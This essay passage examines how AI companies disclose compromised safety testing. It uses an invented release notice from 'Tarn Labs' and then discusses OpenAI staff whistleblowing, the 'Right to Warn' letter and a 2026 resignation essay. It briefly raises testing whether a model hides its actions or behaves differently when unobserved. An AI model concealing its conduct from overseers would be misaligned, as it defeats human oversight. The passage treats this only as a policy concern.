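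### A notice for a release tested for two weeks instead of six

An invented company, Tarn Labs, might publish the following notice on release day:

> **Tarn-4: notice of shortened testing, 16 February**
>
> Tarn Labs tested Tarn-4 for two weeks, from 1 to 14 February, although its safety framework requires six. It completed its automated tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but did not repeat the cyber tests on the final version. Experts spent 60 of a planned 400 hours testing long conversations, and Tarn Labs cancelled an outside study of whether the model hides what it is doing. Tarn Labs expected a competitor to release a similar model on 18 February, and estimated that waiting a month would cost $40 million in sales. It would otherwise have finished the tests. The head of testing asked in writing for four more weeks. The safety committee voted three to two for release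 with restrictions, and Helen Marsh, the chief executive, approved the release on 15 February. Testers see a 5 to 15 percent chance that the missing tests would reveal a fault serious enough to have delayed the release, and they know least about conversations that last several hours. Until the tests are finished, Tarn-4 cannot work unsupervised for more than 30 minutes, and users under 18 keep the previous model. Tarn Labs will finish the tests by 16 March and publish the results by 23 March. If it misses either date, it will withdraw Tarn-4 until the results are public. The regulator and an independent evaluator received the full version of this notice on 15 February.

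The developer's statement "It would otherwise have finished the tests" establishes that competition caused the compromise, which outsiders usually cannot prove. The developer also goes beyond admitting the compromise by promising to withdraw the model. A regulator would still have to decide whether a 5 to 15 percent chance of a serious fault was acceptable for a month, and could insist on immediate withdrawal.

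The notice names the chief executive but not the head of testing, who objected and might suffer for it. Michigan also shielded individuals by usually settling claims in the hospital's name. That protection makes sense for staff who report a problem, but not for the executive who chose to accept the risk.

### Staff as a channel when a company stays silent

A company that wants to hide a compromise will not publish such a notice, so outsiders may depend on its staff to reveal it. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never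 taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to do four things:

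- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- allow open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth request is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide when the internal channels have failed. The employee may be mistaken or may reveal something dangerous. Those risks are smaller if the employee can first go to a regulator with the power to see the evidence. SB 53 now protects such reports, but mainly for staff whose work concerns critical incidents.

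David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an October essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express. He objected to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports his view that this practice makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

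He wanted developers to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of protection keep a single failure from causing a disaster. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him arguing that nobody should build much more capable systems until researchers can ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking".

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," it said. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared was some evidence for this. But Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI waits for problems to occur before fixing them, and pausing after an incident does not address that complaint.

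Robinson's account also shows the limits of a resignation essay. The charges quoted in the press concern OpenAI's culture and incidents that were already public, and don't identify a test that managers cut before a launch. Even readers who believe him may not know which of the 12 reports described hurried work. Robinson thought he should have stayed and pressed for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his own, neither of which makes his account less likely to be true.

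A report to a regulator could be much more specific. An employee could supply the planned and actual length of a test, the written request for more time and the name of the person who refused it. The Tarn Labs notice would contain the same facts, and the regulator could check them without publishing anything useful to attackers. Such reports would also make companies that conceal compromises more likely to be caught, which would give every other company a stronger reason to confess.

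Staff may hesitate to take that step while the line between reporting a danger and mishandling secrets is unclear. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. No public evidence shows that they were trying to expose a risk. Outsiders cannot check the company's explanation, but a regulator with access to the records could.
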